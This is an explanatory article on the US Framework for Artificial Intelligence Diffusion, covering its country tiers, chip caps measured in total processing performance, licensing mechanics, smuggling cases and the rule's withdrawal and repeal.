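# The US AI Diffusion Rule's limits on AI chips by country, and their withdrawal

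## AI chips, export licences and the January 2025 rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which most commentators call the diffusion rule, was a US export regulation that would have limited how many advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips most countries could import from 2025 through 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. The rule capped each of about 150 countries at roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time. It set no cap for 18 allies and partners, and it kept the existing near-ban on sales to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Donald Trump's administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. BIS never enforced the rule and repealed it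 in November 2026.

In the rule's preamble, BIS said the rule was meant to control the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. The rule restricted model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, if the developer kept them private and had used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. It also set numerical limits on chips by country. These limits are of interest beyond trade law because proposals for international agreements on AI often include ceilings on the computing power a state may hold, and governments have very rarely written such ceilings into law.

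### What the chips do and why US law reaches them

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many simple multiplications and additions at once. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and other firms first sold for drawing images in video games. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic on large grids of numbers. The Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, became the usual standard for comparing AI chips. It can perform up to about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (numbers written with 16 binary digits).

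Even at that speed, a single chip is far too slow to train a leading model. One H100 running continuously at its peak would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for models. In practice, chips reach perhaps 40 percent of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, a developer with 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months. The chips also have to work together on the same model, so developers house them in purpose-built data centres and join them with very fast connections.

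Running a trained model also takes chips. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least ten chips. A service with millions of users runs many copies. A limit on chips therefore affects both how widely a country can use AI and whether its companies can build it.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and many go to foreign buyers without passing through the United States. The law firm Covington explains that, under the foreign direct product rule, US export law still covers a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American software, technology or equipment. For advanced AI chips, the diffusion rule extended this coverage to shipments to any country.

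### Licences, and the controls of 2022 and 2023

An export licence is the government's permission to supply specific goods, in a specific quantity, to a specific buyer. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act gives the president power over exports and directs him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the congressional audit office. The department keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them between users within a foreign country. For some transactions it grants a licence exception, a standing permission that lets sellers who meet its conditions proceed without applying for a licence.

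For the rest, BIS publishes in advance how it will review applications. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a particular reason to refuse, such as signs that the buyer is a front for a Chinese company. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case. Neither presumption settles the outcome, but sellers can use it to judge whether an application is worth the trouble. In case-by-case review, officials start with no presumption either way. In January 2026, for example, BIS moved sales to China of the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions listed in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A "policy of denial" is stricter than a presumption of denial, which an applicant can try to overcome. The diffusion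 rule applied a policy of denial to countries that had reached their cap.

The United States had licensed AI chip exports for more than two years before the diffusion rule. In October 2022 BIS required a licence to sell advanced chips to China, and it defined those chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that had slower connections but much the same computing speed. BIS concluded that China could still buy chips that trained models almost as well as the best, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. So in October 2023 it rewrote the definition around computing performance. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam,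 out of concern that Chinese buyers might obtain the chips through a third country, as Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts* (2023) noted. BIS did not limit the total number of chips any country could buy in either year.

Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the same think tank, describes the earlier policy as restrictions on China and a small number of other countries, which the diffusion rule turned into a worldwide system. This somewhat understates the 2023 expansion, but the contrast holds. From January 2025 the regulations required a licence for every destination, including allies, and set out who was exempt, who could get a licence up to a limit, and who should expect a refusal.

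### Total processing performance

A limit on chips needs a unit. Counting the chips themselves would treat an old model and a new one alike, although the new one may do several times the work. BIS instead used total processing performance (TPP), a measure that the October 2023 rule had already adopted to decide which chips to control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's guide, traces the choice to these differences between individual chips. The formula is short:

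TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

For the H100 this gives 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830.

The definition multiplies speed by bit length because a chip can usually trade precision for speed. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rate, so multiplying either rate by its bit length gives the same total. If speed alone counted, a chip's rated performance could double or halve depending on which speed the manufacturer quoted. Where the products differ, the highest one counts. The definition uses the peak speed for ordinary calculations and excludes a mode that skips zeros in the data, for which Nvidia advertises figures twice as high.

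The diffusion rule used TPP both to determine which chips were controlled and to measure the country caps. Broadly, it controlled data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some smaller chips with high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Under the rule's text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws, BIS would add up the TPP of all the controlled chips it had licensed to a country and compare the total with that country's limit.

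Sums of this kind run to hundreds of millions and mean little to most readers, so analysts divide them by 15,830 to convert them into H100 equivalents. The country cap of 790 million TPP becomes about 49,900 H100s, and the up to 26.9 million TPP that a single buyer could import each year without a licence becomes about 1,700. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet published the day the rule was released, gives these limits as 50,000 and roughly 1,700 "advanced GPUs", so the officials who drafted them evidently had the H100 in mind.

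The conversion to H100s is imperfect because TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it counts as one H100, even though it has about three-quarters more memory and runs large models noticeably faster. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, has a TPP of around 36,000 and uses as much of a cap as 2.3 H100s. A country that bought only B200s would therefore reach its cap with fewer than half as many chips as one that bought only H100s.

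### Three groups of countries

The rule placed every country in one of three groups, which lawyers and journalists soon called Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

The exempt countries (Tier 1) were the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The worldwide licence requirement formally applied to them too, but a licence exception lifted it for companies that operated and had their headquarters within the group. The buyer first had to certify, among other things, that it would not pass the chips on to companies outside the group without permission. There was no cap on the number of chips.

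The embargoed countries (Tier 3) were the most restricted group, made up of the 23 states under a US arms embargo and Macau. Covington lists the 23 states: Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. The rule changed little for Tier 3, because BIS had already reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial and continued to do so for any quantity.

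The capped countries (Tier 2) were all those not in the other two tiers. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), published the day the rule was released, officials would presume approval of licence applications until a country's licensed chips reached its allocation, and would deny applications after that. Tier 2 included India, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, the Gulf monarchies that were planning some of the world's largest data centres, and close security partners such as Israel and Singapore. It also included Switzerland, 17 of the 27 members of the European Union (including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece), and 19 of the 32 members of NATO.

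Published counts of this group vary. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, gives a count of about 120 countries, but the definitions lead to a higher number. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 152 remain after subtracting the United States, the 17 exempt partners that are members (Taiwan is not one) and the 23 embargoed states. The regulations use the term "destinations", which includes some places outside the United Nations, such as Kosovo. The exact total therefore depends on what one counts as a country, but no such adjustment brings it down to 120.

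Under the rule, BIS would treat a buyer according to both its location and where the company and its ultimate parent were headquartered. A data centre in Malaysia that belonged to a Chinese firm faced the presumption of denial that applied to China, and the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exception for exempt countries. Otherwise, a company from a capped or embargoed country could have avoided its limits by opening an office in an exempt country such as Germany.

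### Dates

BIS issued the diffusion rule as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has finished commenting on it. BIS had issued the 2022 and 2023 chip controls the same way, partly because it feared that buyers would stockpile chips during a long consultation, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024). The diffusion rule gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The compliance date therefore fell almost four months into the next presidency, so officials who had not written the rule would decide whether to enforce it.

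- 13 January 2025: BIS released the rule, which took effect the same day.
- 15 January 2025: The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it as 90 FR 4544.
- 12 to 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announced the withdrawal and told its staff not to enforce the rule. GAO found two versions of the announcement. A document dated 12 May described the department as having "initiated" a rescission, while a web page of 13 May used the word "announced". The text itself stayed in the regulations.
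- 15 May 2025: Exporters would have had to start complying with the chip controls.
- 19 November 2026: BIS formally repealed the rule through a new regulation, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication. It kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

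## Why the rule's authors chose limits by country

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule as published with its preamble, cites US intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced AI models could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. BIS also expected large economic and social benefits if vetted organisations ran the models securely. It therefore wanted American companies to keep exporting chips, but with some control over where the chips ended up. A month before the rule, Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that how widely the United States should share its AI had received surprisingly little public attention.

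### The trouble with case-by-case licences

The licences that BIS had required for the Gulf states since October 2023 were slow to obtain, as Sam Winter-Levy describes in the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). G42, an Emirati technology company, wanted Nvidia chips. After months of negotiation, it sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, and Washington granted some of the licences. The Biden administration considered the deal a success, but officials doubted they could repeat such a negotiation for every country and every large buyer.

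In most of the world, by contrast, a seller needed no licence unless the buyer belonged to a company from China or another embargoed country, so BIS had little idea how many chips were going where. BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that Chinese companies were using "foreign subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled destinations" to buy chips, as Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) reports. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the new rule, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, compared checking data centres without a baseline list to finding a needle in a haystack. He recalled that BIS had asked the industry in 2023 about building controls into the chips themselves, and that companies had shown little enthusiasm.

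A worldwide licence requirement would give BIS the missing information, but it would also overwhelm a small agency with applications. BIS therefore chose to approve most exports by default. Small orders needed no licence, trusted companies could obtain one standing authorisation, and officials would presume approval for everyone else until a country reached its cap. The cap gave officials a stopping point that they could not have found by reviewing applications one at a time, because an order for 5,000 chips may look harmless whether it is a country's first or its twentieth.

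That still leaves the question of why BIS limited countries when it could have limited only buyers. Part of the answer is arithmetic: a limit per buyer does not restrict the total, because the number of buyers can grow. (The rule kept a gap of this kind for small orders, which did not count towards the cap. Thirty buyers importing 1,700 H100s each would have brought in 51,000 in a year, slightly more than the cap itself.)

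The other part of the explanation is that a company can promise not to resell its chips, but only a government can inspect cargo at the border or prosecute a smuggler. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS chose the exempt countries because it judged that their governments had taken measures against diversion, which means passing exported chips to a buyer or country for which BIS would not have granted a licence. Washington believed that none of the capped countries' governments had yet adopted comparable controls, which explains why Israel and Poland were in the same group as countries with far weaker ties to the United States.

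BIS set the caps for three years at once. In its published answers to exporters' questions, it said it wanted to give industry predictability while reducing the "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters.

### Fewer unwatched chips

The caps were meant to serve three aims, the first of which was to make diversion harder. They would reduce the flow of chips worldwide, leaving a smaller surplus that could be diverted to China. Harithas reads the caps as an admission that the United States could not police every data centre.

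The cap would also indirectly bring large purchases under BIS supervision. A company that wanted more chips than its country's remaining allowance would have to apply for a national authorisation. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, explained on ChinaTalk that authorised companies would have to account for their chips to BIS twice a year, and that BIS could inspect their sites.

### The largest clusters at home

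The second aim was to keep the training of the most capable models in the United States and exempt countries. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in BIS's announcement that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". The White House said it was essential not to "offshore" the technology. By Winter-Levy's account, these officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the ability to develop and run the most capable systems, not just ownership. A foreign government has power over a data centre on its soil even if an American company owns it.

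A cap serves this aim because training a leading model takes a very large number of chips in one place. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set its limits for national authorisations at about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. The ordinary country cap of 49,900 H100s was much lower than those limits. Even so, a country that put all of those chips into one cluster and ran them at 40 percent of their peak could perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for controlled models, in about two months. BIS was relying on American clusters to keep growing while the cap stayed fixed until the end of 2027. Elon Musk had already announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

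Keeping clusters at home also requires enough data centre space. Winter-Levy thought the rule made sense only alongside changes to American energy policy and building permits. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, was more doubtful. He said on ChinaTalk that Western data centres were already short of space, so some of the chips kept out of capped countries could not have been installed elsewhere.

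### Chips as leverage

The rule's third aim was to use computing power as leverage over how AI spreads, according to *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025). Foreign governments and companies wanted American chips, so Washington could ask for something in return. It wanted companies to maintain physical security, protect model weights from theft, and keep their distance from Chinese suppliers. It also wanted governments to adopt export controls like its own, and it offered them a higher cap in exchange for formal assurances.

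A standing cap suited this purpose better than a ban or an open market. It let a country import enough chips for its hospitals, universities and local businesses, but gave its more ambitious companies a reason to negotiate. BIS strengthened that reason by not counting chips bought under a national authorisation towards the cap. This conflicted somewhat with the aim of keeping clusters in the United States, because every concession that brought a country into the American system also let it build more. The lower limits for national authorisations were a compromise between the two aims.

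This kind of leverage depends on buyers having no good alternative. Winter-Levy reported that in January 2025 US officials saw no evidence that China could export AI chips in large numbers. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre abroad with its own advanced chips, and China was still importing and smuggling in Western ones. He added that the leverage might erode as Chinese production grew, and the officials who made this argument knew it was the part of their case most likely to weaken over time.

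The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a different kind of limit in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, written while the Trump administration was considering a replacement for the rule. Importing countries, including allies, would have to uphold US export controls or face strict import limits. The diffusion rule capped a country from the outset and could raise the cap only if its government gave assurances, whereas IAPS would limit a country's imports only if it failed to enforce the controls. A capped country that enforced them well would therefore do better than under the diffusion rule, while an ally that enforced them carelessly would do worse. BIS would also have to judge each government's conduct, which would cause diplomatic disputes.

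### How many chips have reached China

Supporters of the rule relied heavily on the argument that it would limit the diversion of chips to China. The AI developer Anthropic, for instance, told the US government in 2025 that delaying the rule would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. The potential benefit of a cap depended partly on how many chips were being smuggled and by what route.

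No count of smuggled chips exists, so estimates rely on press reports and other public evidence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 a chip, the rough price that Heim gave on ChinaTalk, that is about 33,000 chips, a yearly rate close to the median estimate. This gives the estimate slight support, though both figures rest on incomplete evidence.

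If all of the estimated 140,000 smuggled chips were H100s, they would equal nearly three countries' caps. That is a large number for Chinese developers, but the caps for all 152 countries add up to about 7.6 million H100 equivalents, so the estimated smuggling is less than 2 percent of what the rule would have allowed. Most capped countries would never have come near their limits. The argument that the caps would have used up a worldwide surplus is therefore unconvincing as it stands, and the cap could have mattered only in the few countries where purchases were concentrated.

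Some of China's AI chip supply did not depend on importing finished American chips, so limiting what Malaysia or the Emirates could import would not have reduced it. IAPS cites reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, despite sanctions, made enough silicon dies for Huawei to build one million of its Ascend 910C AI chips.

### Whether a cap would have caught the known cases

Several of the cases that became public in 2025 and 2026 involved too few chips to exceed a cap. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people over exports to China through Malaysia and Thailand, including 400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip. The A100s have a combined TPP of about 2 million, less than a tenth of what one buyer could have imported in a year without a licence. The diffusion rule would still have required the seller to send BIS a certificate from the buyer, which might have given investigators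 a lead.

A month later the department announced a larger case, in which a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty. The participants had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Only licensed chips would have counted towards a country's cap, so even a low cap would not have limited the chips people shipped from the United States without a licence.

The evidence for caps is stronger where the purchases were very large. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese video game business in 2023, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the export controls, and that Singapore's police were also looking into the company. Nvidia said its own checks had found no sign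 of diversion.

Harithas estimates that a country's full allowance of chips would cost roughly $1.25 billion, so Megaspeed alone spent enough to use up most of both host countries' allowances, though purchases before 2025 would not have counted. Under the diffusion rule, Megaspeed would probably have run into the cap or needed a national authorisation, which required an examination of its ownership. Either would have alerted officials to the company. But the cap would also have stopped an honest company of the same size, and officials would not have learned from it who controlled Megaspeed or who was using its chips.

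In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought servers on a similar scale, about $2.5 billion worth since 2024, and that participants had deceived inspectors sent to check on the servers. A country cap might have limited how many servers could have been diverted. The alleged deception suggests that site visits, which the rule's system of authorised companies partly relied on, are a weak safeguard if the buyer knows that inspectors are coming.

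Checks on customers address the ownership question directly without a cap, and BIS has kept them. When it withdrew the rule in May 2025, it warned exporters that they could need a licence or face penalties if they knew a buyer would use chips to train AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. A year later, some companies were still unsure which controls had survived. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers still need a licence to supply subsidiaries of companies from embargoed countries, wherever those subsidiaries are located. This requirement dates from November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

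Location checks can show whether chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Heim described one method on ChinaTalk, in which computers at known places send a signal to the machine and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the machine at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several such measurements narrow the area. IAPS recommends location verification to make enforcement stronger and simpler. If it had been in place, it could have revealed within days that a server had moved from Malaysia to China, whether that server was one of eight or one of 80,000.

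Judging by the public record, customer and location checks would have addressed diversion more directly than the caps. The best argument for a cap is that it pushed large buyers into a system that required these checks. BIS could have achieved much of that by requiring the checks for every large purchase, without setting a national limit.

### Rented chips and open models

A Chinese company can use chips without smuggling them by renting computing power from a data centre abroad and sending its work over the internet. The chips can stay where BIS licensed them. Patel said on ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already a leading customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. Harithas cites a projection that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

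Commentators disagreed about whether the diffusion rule closed this route. Heim said that it did not, while Gibson Dunn described the conditions on rental as an attempt to close a loophole that had troubled BIS for years. *AI Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025) partly supports both views. It required buyers using the exception for exempt countries to promise not to rent out their chips without permission to train controlled models for companies from outside the group. The promise did not cover smaller training runs or the everyday running of finished models, and Winter-Levy said that no existing model was large enough to be controlled. BIS addressed remote access again in November 2026, in the regulation that repealed the diffusion rule.

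The defenders reply that a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing, so they could limit how much computing power a customer gets, and could identify the customer if the government required it. A provider can also cut off a customer, but a seller can't recall a chip that has reached Shenzhen. These are good reasons to regulate cloud companies, but limiting how many chips a country may import adds little to that regulation.

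Openly published models raise a different difficulty, because anyone can download their weights. BIS exempted these models from control. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, reasoning that controlling those would achieve little. A country could benefit from open models without a training cluster or much of its cap. A single company could run about 170 copies of a 400-billion-parameter model on the 1,700 H100s it could import without a licence. Harithas feared that the rule would encourage developers to publish their models' weights, since publication freed the weights from American control, and that China would gain as the most prolific publisher of open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argued more broadly in 2026 that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

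Open models weaken the leverage argument too, because a government that can download a capable model has less reason to make promises in return for the means to train one. IAPS answers that computing power is a bottleneck for using AI as well as for developing it. A ministry can run a downloaded model on a few machines, but offering it to a whole population, or running thousands of copies at once, takes many chips. On this view, a cap still limits how much AI a country can use, even if it no longer determines which models the country can have. This defence is coherent, but it changes the cap's purpose. The White House had promised that the caps would leave enough chips for governments, healthcare providers and local businesses, but a cap that works by rationing everyday use would restrict them as well as the developers it was meant to hold back.

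## How the country cap was set and counted

How much the cap would have limited everyday use depends on what BIS counted towards it and from what date. The counting rules for capped countries were in section 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(B) of the export regulations.

### The text of the cap

Subparagraph (B), which AGORA reproduces, gave each capped country a single allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. A country could use it all in the first months of 2025 but would then get no more until at least 2028. BIS called the figure a "permitted cumulative installed base" to make clear that it did not renew each year.

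BIS planned to measure a country's installed base by adding up the TPP of the controlled chips it licensed to that country from the start of 2025. Chips exported earlier would not have counted, although an installed base would ordinarily include every chip in operation. A country that already had 20,000 H100s could therefore have ended 2027 with 69,900.

Officials would presume approval until the total reached the cap, and would then apply a policy of denial. Two law firms, Gibson Dunn and ArentFox Schiff (in *The Parting Blow*), describe the later stage as a presumption of denial, which is less strict than the regulation's wording. Under subparagraph (C), BIS could raise a country's cap to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, double the original amount, if the country's government gave assurances.

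The regulation counts chips toward the cap "cumulatively beginning in 2025", and part of the preamble also applies the cap to the entire period. But in another passage of the preamble, BIS wrote that it would total the chips licensed "in a given calendar year". Read alone, that passage would have made the cap an annual quota, worth about 150,000 H100s over the three years. It looks like a drafting error, and the regulation is the binding text.

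BIS also changed the starting date for the count on its web page for exporters, from 1 January 2025 to 13 January, the day the rule took effect. Those 12 days hardly matter, but the four months between then and 15 May, when exporters had to start complying, could have affected the count more. Sellers already needed a licence to ship chips to the United Arab Emirates, so BIS could have counted those shipments. They generally didn't need one for Malaysia, so a total of licensed chips would have missed most of what Malaysia bought before 15 May. BIS wrote in the preamble that exports would count from the effective date, but didn't explain how it would count those that had needed no licence.

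### From purchase order to dashboard

Suppose a seller had wanted to send an Indian company 500 servers, each containing eight H100s. The 4,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 63.3 million, more than a buyer could import in a year without a licence. The seller would have had to enter this total on BIS's online form. A seller with customers in several capped countries would have had to file a separate application for each.

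The application also had to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract. Either could be conditional on BIS's approval, but it had to be for an actual sale, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Without this requirement, a company could have reserved much of a country's cap by filing speculative applications. The seller normally had one year to ship the chips and could request an extension.

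This order would have taken 8 percent of India's cap. Twelve such orders would have left about 30 million TPP, less than half of what a thirteenth would need. The regulation did not make clear whether BIS would have licensed part of the thirteenth order or refused all of it. It also did not reserve a share of the cap for particular users, so a single cloud company could have used the whole cap before a university applied, leaving the university with only the small purchases that needed no licence.

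BIS posted a dashboard on 15 January 2025 showing each country's allocation and the TPP licensed to date, and updated it on 10 February. Sellers could see how much of an allocation remained, but the dashboard did not include pending applications, so a seller could still sign a contract and find that others had taken the rest. Governments could also have compared their totals with their neighbours'. BIS promised only aggregate figures, so the dashboard would not have identified buyers.

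### Which country a chip counted against

Many data centres belong to foreign companies, so BIS needed a way to assign their chips to a country. The regulation works well for simple cases but not for all mixed ones.

| Buyer's headquarters | Data centre | Treatment of a licence application |
|---|---|---|
| India | India | Approval presumed until India reached its cap |
| India | Malaysia | Approval presumed until Malaysia reached its cap |
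| China | Malaysia | Denial presumed, whatever remained of Malaysia's cap |
| United States, without a universal or national authorisation | India | Unclear; probably counted against India's cap |
| India | Germany | Unclear; probably no cap |

Subparagraph (B) applied the cap to chips going to a capped country or to a company headquartered in one. Under the provision for exempt countries, officials would presume approval, with no numerical limit, for chips going to an exempt country or to a company headquartered in one. Because either condition was enough, chips going to an American company building in India fell under both provisions, as did chips going to an Indian company building in Germany. The regulation did not establish which provision took priority.

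In its published answers to exporters, BIS gives the example of a company without a universal or national authorisation, whose licensed chips would count against the "host country's" allocation. The regulation likewise totals the chips licensed "to each destination". The count therefore depended on where the chips were located, so chips licensed for an American company's data centre in India would have counted against India's allocation.

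It is unclear whether the American company could have obtained more licences once India had reached its cap. Read literally, the rule allowed this, because officials would still have presumed approval for a company from an exempt country. But American companies would then have had little reason to seek a universal authorisation, which limited the share of their computing power they could place abroad. BIS probably did not intend that result.

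The same answers suggest that the Indian company's chips in Germany would not have counted against any cap, since Germany had none. The company would still have needed licences, because the exception for exempt countries did not cover it. BIS never had to settle either question.

### The cap in chips

BIS based its limits for national authorisations on an analysis of the clusters needed to train the largest models. Its discussion of the country cap contains no comparable calculation, but officials seem to have started from a round number of chips. Every limit for national authorisations is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, which is almost exactly the TPP of one H100. The lowest limit, 633 million, is 40,000 times that amount. At that rate, 50,000 chips come to 791 million TPP, which BIS seems to have rounded down to set the country cap at 790 million.

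These multiples suggest that BIS calculated the cap without the doubled speed Nvidia advertises for the mode that skips zeros. BIS could not have arrived at exact multiples of 15,825 if it had used that speed, and the definition of TPP excludes the mode. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* (2025), a brief from an Indian defence think tank, disagrees and argues for using the doubled speed because BIS asked for the highest rate a manufacturer quotes. An H100 would then have a TPP of 31,664, and the cap would allow only about 24,950 of them.

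IDSA also cites an article in The Diplomat that gave the cap as about 50,000 A100s. The A100 has a TPP of about 4,990, so the cap would have allowed some 158,000 of them. The same difference affects Harithas's estimate that the cap was roughly double the computing power behind GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on about 25,000 A100s. The cap was roughly double in number of chips but more than six times as large in TPP.

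The table converts 790 million TPP into the equivalent number of chips for each of three Nvidia generations. The power figures are based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per newer chip. Both values include the chip's share of power for server and network equipment, but not cooling.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the cap | 16-bit operations per second, in quintillions | Power |
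|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 49,900 | 49 | 70 MW |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 49 | 44 MW |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 33 | 26 MW |

Because a newer chip uses up more of the fixed total, a country that bought B200s would have received 56 percent fewer chips than one that bought H100s, but the same 16-bit computing power. It would also have needed less electricity and floor space.

The GB300 is an exception because Nvidia designed it to be especially fast on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly for running finished models. It performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and multiplying by four gives its TPP of 60,000. On 8-bit and 16-bit numbers it is hardly faster than a B200. Since TPP is calculated at whichever bit length gives the highest result, a country that filled its cap with GB300s would have had about a third less 16-bit arithmetic than one that filled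 it with H100s. The cap would therefore have become tighter for buyers that wanted to train models at 16 bits.

Harithas extended the conversion to 2027. He used an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the performance of machine-learning hardware doubles every 1.9 years, and concluded that the cap would by then allow only about 6,370 of the latest chips. His arithmetic is correct, but Nvidia's leading chips have improved somewhat faster than he assumed. Their TPP rose 3.8-fold from the H100 of 2022 to the GB300 of 2025, doubling about every 19 months. At that pace, the cap would allow closer to 5,400 of the latest chips in 2027. Harithas cautioned that future chips might improve by more or less than he projected.

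His conclusion that the falling number would limit "the compute available" to capped countries is less convincing. If 6,370 chips from 2027 provide as much computing power as 49,900 H100s, a capped country has lost none and has only fallen behind countries that can keep buying.

BIS's figures measure that decline better. To keep the limits for national authorisations about a year behind the largest clusters, BIS raised them eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The cap for a whole country was 25 percent higher than the limit for one authorised company at the beginning of 2025, but would have been only 16 percent of that limit by 2027. BIS therefore planned for the cap to shrink quickly relative to the leading clusters, whatever happened to the number of chips.

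### Power and cost

The 70 megawatts needed for 49,900 H100s covers only the computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses typically add about a quarter, making the total roughly 88 megawatts. A data centre of that size is large but far from the largest. Its computing equipment would use about a ninth of the capacity that ByteDance was expected to lease in Malaysia by 2027.

Because the cap was set in TPP, the amount of computing it allowed stayed roughly the same as chips became more efficient, while the power required fell. A limit set in megawatts would have allowed more computing with each improvement in efficiency. With 70 megawatts, a country could run about 35,000 GB300s, which have a combined TPP of 2.1 billion, nearly three times the cap.

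Harithas's estimate of $1.25 billion to fill the cap works out at about $25,000 for each H100. At $30,000 each, the total would be $1.5 billion. Both figures cover only the chips. If servers, networking and installation added another 50%, the total would be between $1.9 billion and $2.3 billion. Filling the cap with B200s, at an assumed $40,000 each, would have cost about $880 million for the chips. The cap would therefore have limited a wealthy government or a large cloud company more than the cost would.

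### Licences and chips in place

BIS could count licences from its own records, but a licence is only permission to ship. If a buyer cancelled half an order after BIS approved it, the full amount would already have been in the country's total, and the regulation included no procedure for subtracting the unused part.

Broken chips raise a similar problem. In the preamble, BIS wrote that chips would stop counting after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". The regulation applied this only to national authorisations and did not mention it for the country cap. Authorised companies had to report such losses twice a year, but the rule did not require this of ordinary licence holders. BIS could have added the requirement to individual licences. Otherwise, it would have had to rely on buyers to volunteer the information.

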